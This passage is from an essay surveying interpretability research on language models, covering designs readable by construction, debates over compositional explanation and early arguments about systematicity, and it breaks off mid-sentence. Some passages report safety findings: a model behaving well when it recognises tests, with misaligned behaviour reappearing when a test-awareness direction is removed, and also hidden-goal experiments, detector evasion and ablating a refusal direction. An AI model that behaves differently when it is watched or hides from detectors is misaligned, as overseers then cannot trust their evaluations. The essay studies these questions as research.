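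*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, applies the argument to language models. Ordinary training doesn't require activations to divide into meaningful units, so a method that looks for such units may find ones the model doesn't use. For example, a researcher can train a classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations with perfect accuracy even if the model ignores that information. Training also involves chance, so two models that predict equally well can work differently inside, and a faithful explanation of one may contradict a faithful explanation of the other.

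Madsen and colleagues also set conditions that an explanation should meet. The variables it names must be part of the computation that produces the output. It must predict the effect of changing a variable before anyone makes the change, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. It must also describe each variable accurately and specify what share of the prediction the variables together account for and what remains unexplained. The designs researchers have tried vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

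### Words as sums of senses

The Backpack, a design from 2023, makes the contribution of each word readable. In an ordinary model, it is hard to say by the last layer which word contributed what. A Backpack keeps a fixed set of sense vectors for each word in its vocabulary and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far. In the notation of *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese characters, the sum after n words is

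oₙ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α_ℓₙⱼ C(xⱼ)_ℓ.

Here C(xⱼ)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the j-th word, and α_ℓₙⱼ is a non-negative weight. The dot product of oₙ with each vocabulary word's own vector gives that word's score. The scores are therefore sums as well, and each sense always raises the scores of the same next words, by an amount that depends only on its weight.

Suppose a text ends with "river bank", and compare "loan" and "erosion" as next words. (The senses and numbers are invented.) At full weight, one sense of "bank" adds 4 to the score of "loan". The model gives this sense a weight of 0.1, so "loan" scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. At full weight, a second sense of "bank" adds 3 to the score of "erosion", and a sense of "river" adds 1. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so "erosion" scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.9. The difference of 2.5 makes "erosion" about 12 times as likely as "loan". Without the second sense of "bank",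 the score of "erosion" falls to 0.5 and the two words are almost equally likely. Anyone can calculate this effect without running the model again.

The senses in a trained Backpack don't line up with dictionary entries, because nothing in training specifies what a word sense is. According to *Backpack Language Models* (2023), sense 12 of almost any word favours related words, sense 3 favours words that often come straight after that word, and sense 14 of a verb favours its likely objects.

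The weakness of a Backpack is in the weights, which set how much each readable sense contributes to the sum. A separate function computes them from the whole text, and nothing requires that function to be readable. In the example, the difficult step is recognising that this bank belongs to a river, and the sum shows only the result. The weights can also carry any information about the context that helps prediction. However, a weight can reduce a sense to zero but can't reverse it. To handle "not good", a Backpack can't flip the sign of a sense of "good", so it has to rely on other senses of "good" or on those of "not".

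### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model first predicts which concepts from a named list apply to its input, then computes its answer from those concepts. A classifier of film reviews might have one concept for praise of the acting and another for complaints about the film's length. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) brought the idea to language models by training individual neurons to represent named concepts. The paper covers text generation as well as classification, on datasets of more than 500,000 texts.

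Nobody can list every concept that a general language model needs. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, therefore combines named concepts with unnamed ones. It has 8.4 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). The model is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns by filling in blanked-out tokens and can fill in several at once. After the last ordinary layer, it splits each token's vector h into three pieces:

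h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The number kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the activation of named concept i, and Kᵢ is that concept's direction. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the activations and directions of unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The residual ε is the rest of h. The model scores a possible token y by taking the dot product of h with a vector W_y, so each concept contributes separately to the score. If "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with the vector for "olive", the concept adds 1.8 to the score of "olive".

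The names come from Atlas, an automated system that labels passages of the training text. Each label covers a passage of roughly 150 to 250 tokens but doesn't show which tokens express the concept. Training therefore requires only that the concept be active somewhere in the passage. If two tokens have activations of 0.5 and the rest have activations of 0, the combined probability that the concept is active somewhere in the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

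To check the labels, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses people saw a recognisable idea, and in 17% they saw mostly noise. People then rated several possible names for each of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These results show how well the names fit the training text, but not whether an activation inside the model carries only what its name suggests.

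Information can get around the named concepts in several ways. The equation for h is always true, because ε is defined as whatever part of h the concepts don't account for. If every concept were useless, ε would equal h and the model would predict as well as before. The unnamed concepts can also carry information that nobody has described. Even a named concept can leak information that its name doesn't describe. For example, if the activation for "sports" is slightly higher when the text is about women, the model can use it as a signal of gender.

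Guide Labs tries to limit all of these during training. It randomly drops the residual, penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and often replaces the model's activations for named concepts with the labels from Atlas. In the company's own measurements, concepts account for a greater share of each prediction in larger models and match their names better.

Every active concept in *Steerling-8B* is a term in the sum and changes the scores. But if the same information also passes through the residual, switching off the concept may not change the decision. This partly supports one forum commenter's objection that a model trained this way could look interpretable while its labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions.

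The larger limitation is that the split comes at the very end of the model. It shows that "Mediterranean cuisine" made "olive" more likely, but not how the earlier layers identified that as the passage's topic. The concept module has only 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. *Interpretability without actionability*, an outside test of Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was more negative, and concludes in its subtitle that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors.

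### Experts and routers

Mixture-of-experts models divide the work among separate blocks of neurons. Each feed-forward layer has several blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. With eight experts, for instance, the router might pick the third and the seventh and give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The layer's output is then

y = 0.7 E₃(x) + 0.3 E₇(x),

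where x is the vector entering the layer and E₃ and E₇ are the two experts. The other six do nothing for this token. Engineers use the design because it saves computation, but it also leaves a record of which part of the model handled which token. (The experts normally train together, although some researchers train modules separately and combine them later.)

This record would be most useful if the experts matched human categories, with one for French and another for arithmetic. Ordinary training works against that. Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, so engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use. If half the training text is English prose and eight experts have to share the tokens equally, no single expert can handle all the English. Training has to divide it among several experts, and the divisions need not match categories that people have words for.

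*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduced a model called MoE-X. Its router favours experts whose activations are likely to be easier to interpret, instead of choosing for performance alone. The paper notes that earlier studies had found neurons in mixture-of-experts models to be less polysemantic, but had not explained why. In MoE-X, the readable parts are the neurons inside the experts, and an expert as a whole is not guaranteed to have a subject.

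### Models in which most weights are zero

Backpacks, concept bottlenecks and experts all leave large parts of the computation as hard to read as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make all of it readable. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to just a few entries of a token's vector, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many entries.

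The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each of which required the model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every node outside it was frozen at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one entry that a component reads or writes. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. They then compared the sparse models with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

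The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string to determine which mark the model predicts.

A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. In a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of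 error from the circuit, and the full model did fail on long lists. It also failed when they put unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

Predicting a new failure is better evidence than a tidy diagram, but the circuits have not passed every test. Deleting a circuit's few nodes badly hurts performance on the task, so the model does depend on them. However, freezing the other nodes at their averages is a lenient test of whether they matter. Replacing them with values from other texts is stricter, and in the researchers' early work, the circuits did much worse on this test. The researchers also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

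A circuit also explains only what a weight does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could describe a single weight's role across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero, collected the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. Then they restored the weight only where the function returned true. The description succeeded if this recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to return true on no more than half of the tokens, because otherwise a function that always returned true would pass.

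On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In another sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, 0.4% passed. Weight sparsity helps, but in both sparse models the test left at least 85% of the nonzero weights without a reliable description. Some of these weights may have roles that the functions couldn't express, because the functions could refer only to nearby tokens. Even a successful function describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Drori, who trained the story models, warned in the title of a 2026 post about them that weight-sparse circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful".

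Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores, which handle scattered numbers better. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Reaching smaller circuits and better predictions together is possible by making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights. However, the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

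### Can readable models compete?

Few people will use a readable model if an unreadable one is much better. Gao and colleagues accept this objection to their own design and say that training frontier models this way will not be feasible. Guide Labs rejects the objection and argues that readable structure can be added without making a model much worse. These positions are compatible because the two designs make different amounts of the model readable. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B splits only the last step of its computation into readable parts, whereas Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model makes every step readable.

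The evidence for a low cost comes mostly from the company. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), its summary of the technical report, compares Steerling-8B with other models of similar size on seven standard tests:

| Model | Training computation, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
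| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models. Guide Labs says Steerling-8B outperforms models trained with comparable amounts of computation. That is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, another diffusion model, which scored 10 points higher. All of these models were far behind the frontier by 2026. They learned from different data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

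A better experiment compared models trained with and without the concept module, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of a thousand. At each level, the models with concepts predicted text slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with more computation. If the trend continues, a much larger model could have named concepts and predict text only slightly worse, though the layers underneath would still be opaque.

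Supporters of weight-sparse models can reply to this objection that the models don't need to compete with dense ones. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of them, up to the ability of GPT-3, for researchers to study as biologists study fruit flies. This would help if dense models contain the same kinds of circuit, and there is some evidence that they do. The same tokens are hard for both kinds of model to predict, although some tokens may be hard for any model. Both kinds also make the same mistake on long lists, which is stronger evidence because the researchers predicted it from the details of one circuit.

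The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between matching layers that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded the pair when a computation could begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. The researchers then took the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to the part that records whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

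Both experiments used models with only four layers. A readable counterpart to an entire frontier model would cost too much, so the researchers suggest building one for a narrow set of texts, such as those in which a model might deceive someone or refuse a request. They acknowledge that this may not be enough, because more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

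## The case that understanding parts does not add up to understanding the whole

Even if researchers accurately described every part of a language model, they would still have to combine the descriptions into an account of what the model does. Critics doubt that this step would work, whether the parts were found by searching a trained model or designed to be readable.

### Transistors and trained networks

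John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gave a short argument for this doubt in 2022. It has three premises:

1. He understands transistors. A high voltage at a transistor's gate lets current flow between two other terminals, and a low voltage stops it.
2. He understands how to connect them. He knows how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code for the processor, write a compiler for a language such as Python, and use Python to program and train a neural network.
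3. He does not really understand what goes on inside the trained network.

If understanding a system's parts and connections always led to understanding the system, Wentworth would understand trained networks. He doesn't, so it doesn't always.

Wentworth drew a similar conclusion about supervision. A person could watch one logic gate while a program runs and confirm that it does nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program. He was thinking of plans to hire thousands of researchers and give each one a small circuit to interpret. As the pieces get smaller, more of the work lies in reassembling them, which he called the central unsolved problem.

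A computer chip is compositional in the formal sense, but a person who worked through the rule for combining its parts would get a prediction of what the chip does without an explanation of why.

The argument also depends on what it means to understand a part. Wentworth knows what each transistor does, but not what it contributes to the network's choice of words. Researchers who look for features and circuits want parts they can describe by what they contribute, such as "this feature represents Texas". Wentworth's example leaves open whether such descriptions combine into an understanding of the whole network, so researchers can't assume that they do.

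Ivan Vendrov replied that nobody who favours splitting problems into pieces would disagree with Wentworth's conclusion, because they believe only that people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable system. People have done this with semiconductor factories that have billions of components and with the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Vendrov considers keeping a large system understandable to be mostly a matter of engineering.

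Wentworth and Vendrov are both right, because "not guaranteed" is a weaker claim than "not possible". The transistor example shows that understanding some kinds of parts doesn't produce an understanding of the whole, but not that every choice of parts would fail. The same chip can run a spreadsheet program, and the programmers who wrote the program understand it without thinking about transistors. They think in terms of functions, each with a statement of what it requires and what it returns, so that other programmers can use it without reading its code.

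Nobody writes such statements when training a language model. Vendrov's examples therefore support building models from readable parts more than finding parts in existing models. But he worried that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build. The large amount of compute that weight-sparse models need is consistent with that worry.

Others in the same discussion questioned how well anyone understands factories and kernels. One pointed out that people understand such systems at a high level but not well enough for solid guarantees, and kernel developers do keep fixing bugs that nobody foresaw. Another suggested that the outcome depends on the connections between the parts, and that a fairly large network of well-behaved parts is likely to behave well if the parts interact in few unexpected ways. Wentworth called this a good description of his view. It is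 also close to Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems.

Some critics make the stronger claim that the whole system may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict its behaviour faster than by running it. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment will plausibly be irreducible, so detailed knowledge of its internals would not give reliable predictions. Even then, some predictions could remain easy. A person who can't predict a chess program's next move without running it may still be able to tell from the code that it will never make an illegal one. Much of what people want to know about a language model is of this kind, such as whether it will ever help with a certain crime.

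A model may also have a property that no single part of it has. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, one speaker argues that listing every type of feature in a model to check that none is dangerous could miss deception, because deception could be so diffuse that no part of the model is deceptive. For example, one part might track what the reader believes, another what the reader would like to hear, and a third might favour text that pleases the reader. Each part has harmless uses, but together they could lead the model to tell people comforting falsehoods. A list of the parts would not reveal this, although an account of how they interact might.

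### How small errors combine

Even when the descriptions do combine, they have to be very accurate. Suppose an explanation needs 20 parts, each description has a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole explanation is correct is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If errors are independent, each description in a set of 20 would need a 99.74% chance of being correct for the whole explanation to have a 95% chance. If each description had only a 95% chance, the chance of correctly describing all 150 components that Bushnaq and colleagues found behind "The princess lost her" would be about 1 in 2,200.

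Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. If the same language model writes all the descriptions, it may make the same kind of mistake about many parts at once. Even if each description has a 95% chance of being correct, the share of entirely correct explanations could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% when errors always occur together. It could be 0% when they never do, because 20 × 5% is 100%, so every explanation could contain exactly one wrong description.

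Whether a description of one part is true can also depend on the other parts. When a researcher ablates one part of a language model, other parts sometimes make up for the loss. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind calls this self-repair in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and blames it for the lack of clean information from such experiments. If a model needs only one of two parts to answer correctly, ablating either part alone won't change the answer, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will describe each as unnecessary. Each description has passed its test, but anyone who combines them will wrongly conclude that the model can do without both parts at once.

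Testing an explanation as a whole catches some of these mistakes. Suppose a correct explanation always passes a certain test, and one with at least one error passes a fifth of the time. After a pass, the chance that the 20-part explanation is entirely correct rises from 36% to 74%. Lindsey and colleagues ran a test like this when they swapped Texas features for California ones, because the result depended on several parts working together as described.

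### Starting from the whole

Some researchers think it is a mistake to begin with small parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have properties that a few of their components would not have. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own decisions either. A driver who chooses one parking space over another may have been influenced by too many small things to name.

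The weather is a less helpful example than it seems, because forecasts are built from parts. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, apply the laws of physics to each box, and calculate how neighbouring boxes affect each other. These boxes are far larger than molecules, so the example is a good reason to look for parts of the right size, as researchers did when they gave up on single neurons and turned to features.

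Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to explain in a paragraph. Its weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short summary were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous.

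This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out most of the model. The point about rare cases matters even there. The short explanations that Bushnaq and colleagues produced left out most of what their model had learned late in training. But a short explanation can cover unusual cases, at least for a simple task in a small model. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit did so for long lists.

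In the rest of the essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott review the field's record and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset, where it responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task, and the components they found explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

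These methods have a mixed record, but they did not all fail in the same way. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, did better than saliency maps when Bricken and colleagues tried them on a model with shuffled weights. The BERT result is closer to a general warning that a description can fit one set of texts and fail on another.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. In its simplest form, a researcher chooses a property, such as honesty, and writes two sets of prompts that differ in it. One set might ask the model to answer truthfully and the other might ask it to lie. The researcher records the activations at one layer, averages them within each set, and subtracts:

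v = average(h, honest prompts) − average(h, dishonest prompts).

The result v is a direction in activation space. To read the property in a new text, the researcher takes the dot product of v with the activation vector h. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the model more honest, and a negative one less.

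For example, suppose activations have two entries. Honest prompts average (3, 2) and dishonest ones average (1, 2). Subtracting the dishonest average from the honest one removes the 2 they share and gives v = (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages is (2, 2), which scores 4. A new text with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 5, so it falls on the honest side. Subtracting v once from that activation gives (0.5, 4), which scores 1 and falls on the dishonest side.

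The researcher doesn't need to know how the model computes the property or what the individual neurons do. But the quality of the direction depends on the prompts. If the honest prompts are also more formal, v will mix honesty with formality, and steering along it will change both. A direction also doesn't show which later computations use the information.

Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, which, according to the essay, has made models more honest, harder to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. These claims come from the method's developers. The essay also argues that because a model often keeps much of its behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, the organisation of the components must matter more than any one of them. This may be true of layers but not of smaller or differently chosen parts. A direction for honesty is itself a feature, and representation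 engineering and sparse autoencoders can find the same direction. The two methods differ in whether a person names the concept before or after the search.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025 it had largely given up on reverse-engineering entire networks, in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a concrete problem, tries the simplest method that might work, and measures whether it does.

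Their leading example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team found a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

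This result was useful and required very little understanding, though the 8% is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind warns that the main difficulty in such work is confirming that the behaviour appears because the model no longer suspects a test, rather than as a side effect of interfering with its activations.

The pragmatists call such problems proxy tasks, because the real aim is to control future models that nobody can study yet. Success on a good proxy task would convince a sceptic that the method had made progress towards that aim. Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Researchers can also test a claim about a mechanism through its consequences. For instance, if a single direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, ablating that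 direction should make it comply.

Google DeepMind contrasts these tasks with the usual scores for sparse autoencoders, which measure how accurately a few features can reproduce the activations. A perfect score would be wonderful but seems out of reach, and nobody knows how much error is acceptable or what a small improvement allows researchers to do. The team gives further reasons for abandoning the larger goal:

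- features may spread across several layers;
- models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a prediction of one token explains little;
- models that are readable by design show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete.

It still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and objects mainly to judging it by a different standard.

A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that lies without announcing it. The team recommends that researchers keep testing their own results for such gaps. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that otherwise supports the approach, objects that this gives researchers no way to notice when a task has stopped measuring what they care about.

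Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also disagreed about how science progresses. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that having to show results within ten years would have steered them away from the work. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right about different discoveries, and neither argument shows whether a simple theory of language models exists.

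### The case for aiming at full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the larger goal of understanding a model, which he compares to using a proper debugger on a faulty program. A programmer who prints out a few values at a time gets hints that may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is cooperative or that it is only pretending to be.

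His other reason is that future models will probably differ greatly from today's. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If researchers know why it works, they have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

Gao argues that non-practical tasks can also give useful feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the activations that its description predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations inside the model with activations from other texts wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the model's output should stay about the same.

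Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He sees this as room to improve, but a pragmatist could reasonably conclude that the goal is too far away. Which reading is better depends on whether scores on the weaker measures are improving, and Gao gives one comparison. The circuit that picks "Mary" in GPT-2 small contains more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and doesn't cover the feed-forward layers. His team's circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and pass a somewhat stricter ablation test.

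The comparison overstates the progress, because GPT-2 is an ordinary model and Gao's team designed its own models to be readable. Gao acknowledges this but expects that similar techniques could work on existing models. He proposes next building a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, hoping that what researchers learn from it will help them build the one after that.

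A commenter replying to Gao asks what full understanding could mean. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Someone might instead aim to answer any given question after enough study, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong. Rough arguments might be enough in practice, except that models repair themselves and contain attention heads that push against the correct answer. If researchers settle for whatever partial understanding they can get, the commenter sees little difference between them and the pragmatists.

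Supporters answer that partial understanding of mechanisms could still stay useful longer than a simple detector. Training a model against a deception detector rewards the model for hiding whatever the detector measures, but a researcher who knows why a signal appears may be able to correct the cause. This is still only a hope, and one supporter said that even promising approaches might need ten years of work and a lot of help from AI.

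A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay suggested that researchers might find a good explanation for every small set of texts and still have no explanation that covers them all. For example, a component could have one role in legal documents and another in poetry, and the two descriptions could conflict on a poem about a contract. Researchers would need to know what properties an explanation must have to combine with others, because more explanations of the same kind would not solve the problem.

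### Conditions for explanations that combine

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, to describe how models and explanations fit together. It represents a model as a diagram of boxes, which stand for processes, and wires, which carry information between them. The diagram shows the model's structure, and a separate assignment specifies what each box computes. An interpretation then gives human meanings to some or all of the pieces. In a model of images, for example, it might label one wire "brightness" and that wire's values 0 and 1 "dark" and "bright".

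Almost any model has such a diagram, including the ones behind chatbots, but its boxes usually have no prior meaning. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable when its diagram has many parts that do have meanings, as in a decision tree or a model of causes and effects. They leave open how to train a model to have this kind of structure.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to already trained models. They want an explanation of the parts to determine an explanation of the whole, and they set three conditions for this.

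Labels must agree with behaviour. Write ⟦f⟧ for what part f actually computes. Let S(f) be the description a researcher gives to the part because of its place in the model, and let C(⟦f⟧) be the description that follows from observing what it does. For every part with a description,

S(f) = C(⟦f⟧).

A neuron labelled "past tense" fails this condition if it responds just as strongly to verbs in the present.

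Agreement alone is too easy, since "a mathematical function" is a true description of every part. Each description must therefore contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the part from it. If R is the procedure for rebuilding, the difference between the original and the copy must stay within a tolerance ε:

d(⟦f⟧, R(S(f))) ≤ ε.

Many explanations can meet both conditions, including a complete list of a model's weights. Gauderis and colleagues therefore prefer the shortest. They measure length as the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and each part, plus an amount for relating the parts to concepts that people understand.

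Their example is a small model that identifies an animal and its colour. It receives 64 numbers and produces four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire, and compare three ways of drawing the model:

| Version | Weights | Boxes and wires | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block from all inputs to all scores | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
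| Animal and colour branches with a shared step | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour branches | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

In the version with a shared step, a box turns half the inputs into four intermediate numbers. The animal branch uses these numbers, while the colour branch uses them together with the other half of the inputs. A description of the shared box has to mention both animals and colours. In the last version, the colour branch uses only its own half of the inputs. This removes eight weights and a wire, saving 80 bits, and lets a person describe each branch without mentioning the other.

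The shorter version is faithful only if the colour branch wasn't using the four shared numbers. If a certain coat colour was more common in one of the animals, the model might have learned to use the animal as a clue to the colour, and removing the connection between the shared numbers and the colour branch would change its answers. Searching for short descriptions can therefore help us find parts that are already separate, but we should reject any description that separates parts the model uses together.

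The same framework helps explain a trade-off among existing methods. A per-layer transcoder has to match each layer separately, so it can't use a single part to represent a mechanism that spans several layers. A method that has to match only the whole model's output can find such a mechanism, but the parts it produces may not correspond to anything in particular in the original model.

Gauderis and colleagues proved that a shorter description of the model always gives a shorter explanation if the method for counting bits assigns fewer bits to models that people find easier to interpret. Nobody has shown that any existing method does so. The condition assumes a link between simplicity and understanding that an experiment would have to establish. Their example doesn't use such a method, and they chose its bit counts of 8 and 16 for illustration.

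The paper contains no experiments on trained models or with people. It suggests using tensor networks, which represent large tables of numbers as products of smaller ones, to make the search practical. It also acknowledges that ordinary measures of length assume a reader with unlimited computing power, so they model people poorly.

A more basic difficulty is that errors within the tolerance ε can grow when the parts are combined. If every description is exact, combining the rebuilt parts gives back the original model. If each is slightly wrong, the result depends on how much the parts shrink or amplify errors. In a chain of 20 parts that each add an error of up to 0.01, the total stays below 0.02 if every part halves the error it receives, but can reach almost 10,500 if every part doubles it. Gauderis and colleagues don't give a bound that would distinguish these cases, so an explanation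 could pass their test on every part and still be badly wrong about the model.

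## Do language models build the meaning of a phrase from its words?

An explanation that breaks a language model into parts can be faithful only if the model itself combines parts. Phrases are a good test because their parts are easy to see and people can judge what each one contributes. Decades before the first large language models, philosophers and cognitive scientists were arguing about whether neural networks could build phrases from words.

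### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument starts from systematicity, their name for the earlier observation about sleeping dogs and waking cats. Systematicity also applies to word order, since anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. A tourist with a phrasebook might learn one of these sentences without the other, but a fluent speaker who understands one always understands the other.

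Their second premise explains this fact. Suppose that thinking "the dog bites the man" involves separate mental symbols for the dog, the man and biting, arranged in a structure. Anyone who can build this thought then has everything they need to build "the man bites the dog". Mental processes can also respond to the structure, so a rule such as "whoever fills the subject's place did the biting" works for any pair of animals. Systematicity then follows from how the mind works.

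The third premise is that neural networks don't have representations with this kind of structure. If a network has one unit each for "dog", "bites" and "man", the same three units are active for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and nothing shows who bit whom. A designer could give each sentence its own unit, but then a network could have the unit for one sentence and lack the unit for the other. Someone could train a network to handle both sentences, but networks in general aren't guaranteed to do so.

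Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network without structured representations can't explain systematicity, and that one with them is only a way of building a symbol-processing machine out of neurons, not a new theory of the mind.

Only the first half of the dilemma is a problem for people who want to break language models into parts, because they would welcome finding symbols built out of neurons.

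### Binding words to roles

Paul Smolensky's answer, which he set out in full in 1990, was a way to put structure into a vector. Suppose the vectors for three words are

dog = (1, 2), bites = (0, 2), man = (3, 1).

Adding the word vectors gives (4, 5) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A network that represents sentences this way doesn't record who bit whom, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

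Smolensky's method gives each role in the sentence a vector too. Let the role of biter be (1, 1) and the role of victim be (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, we multiply every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The result is called a tensor product, written ⊗:

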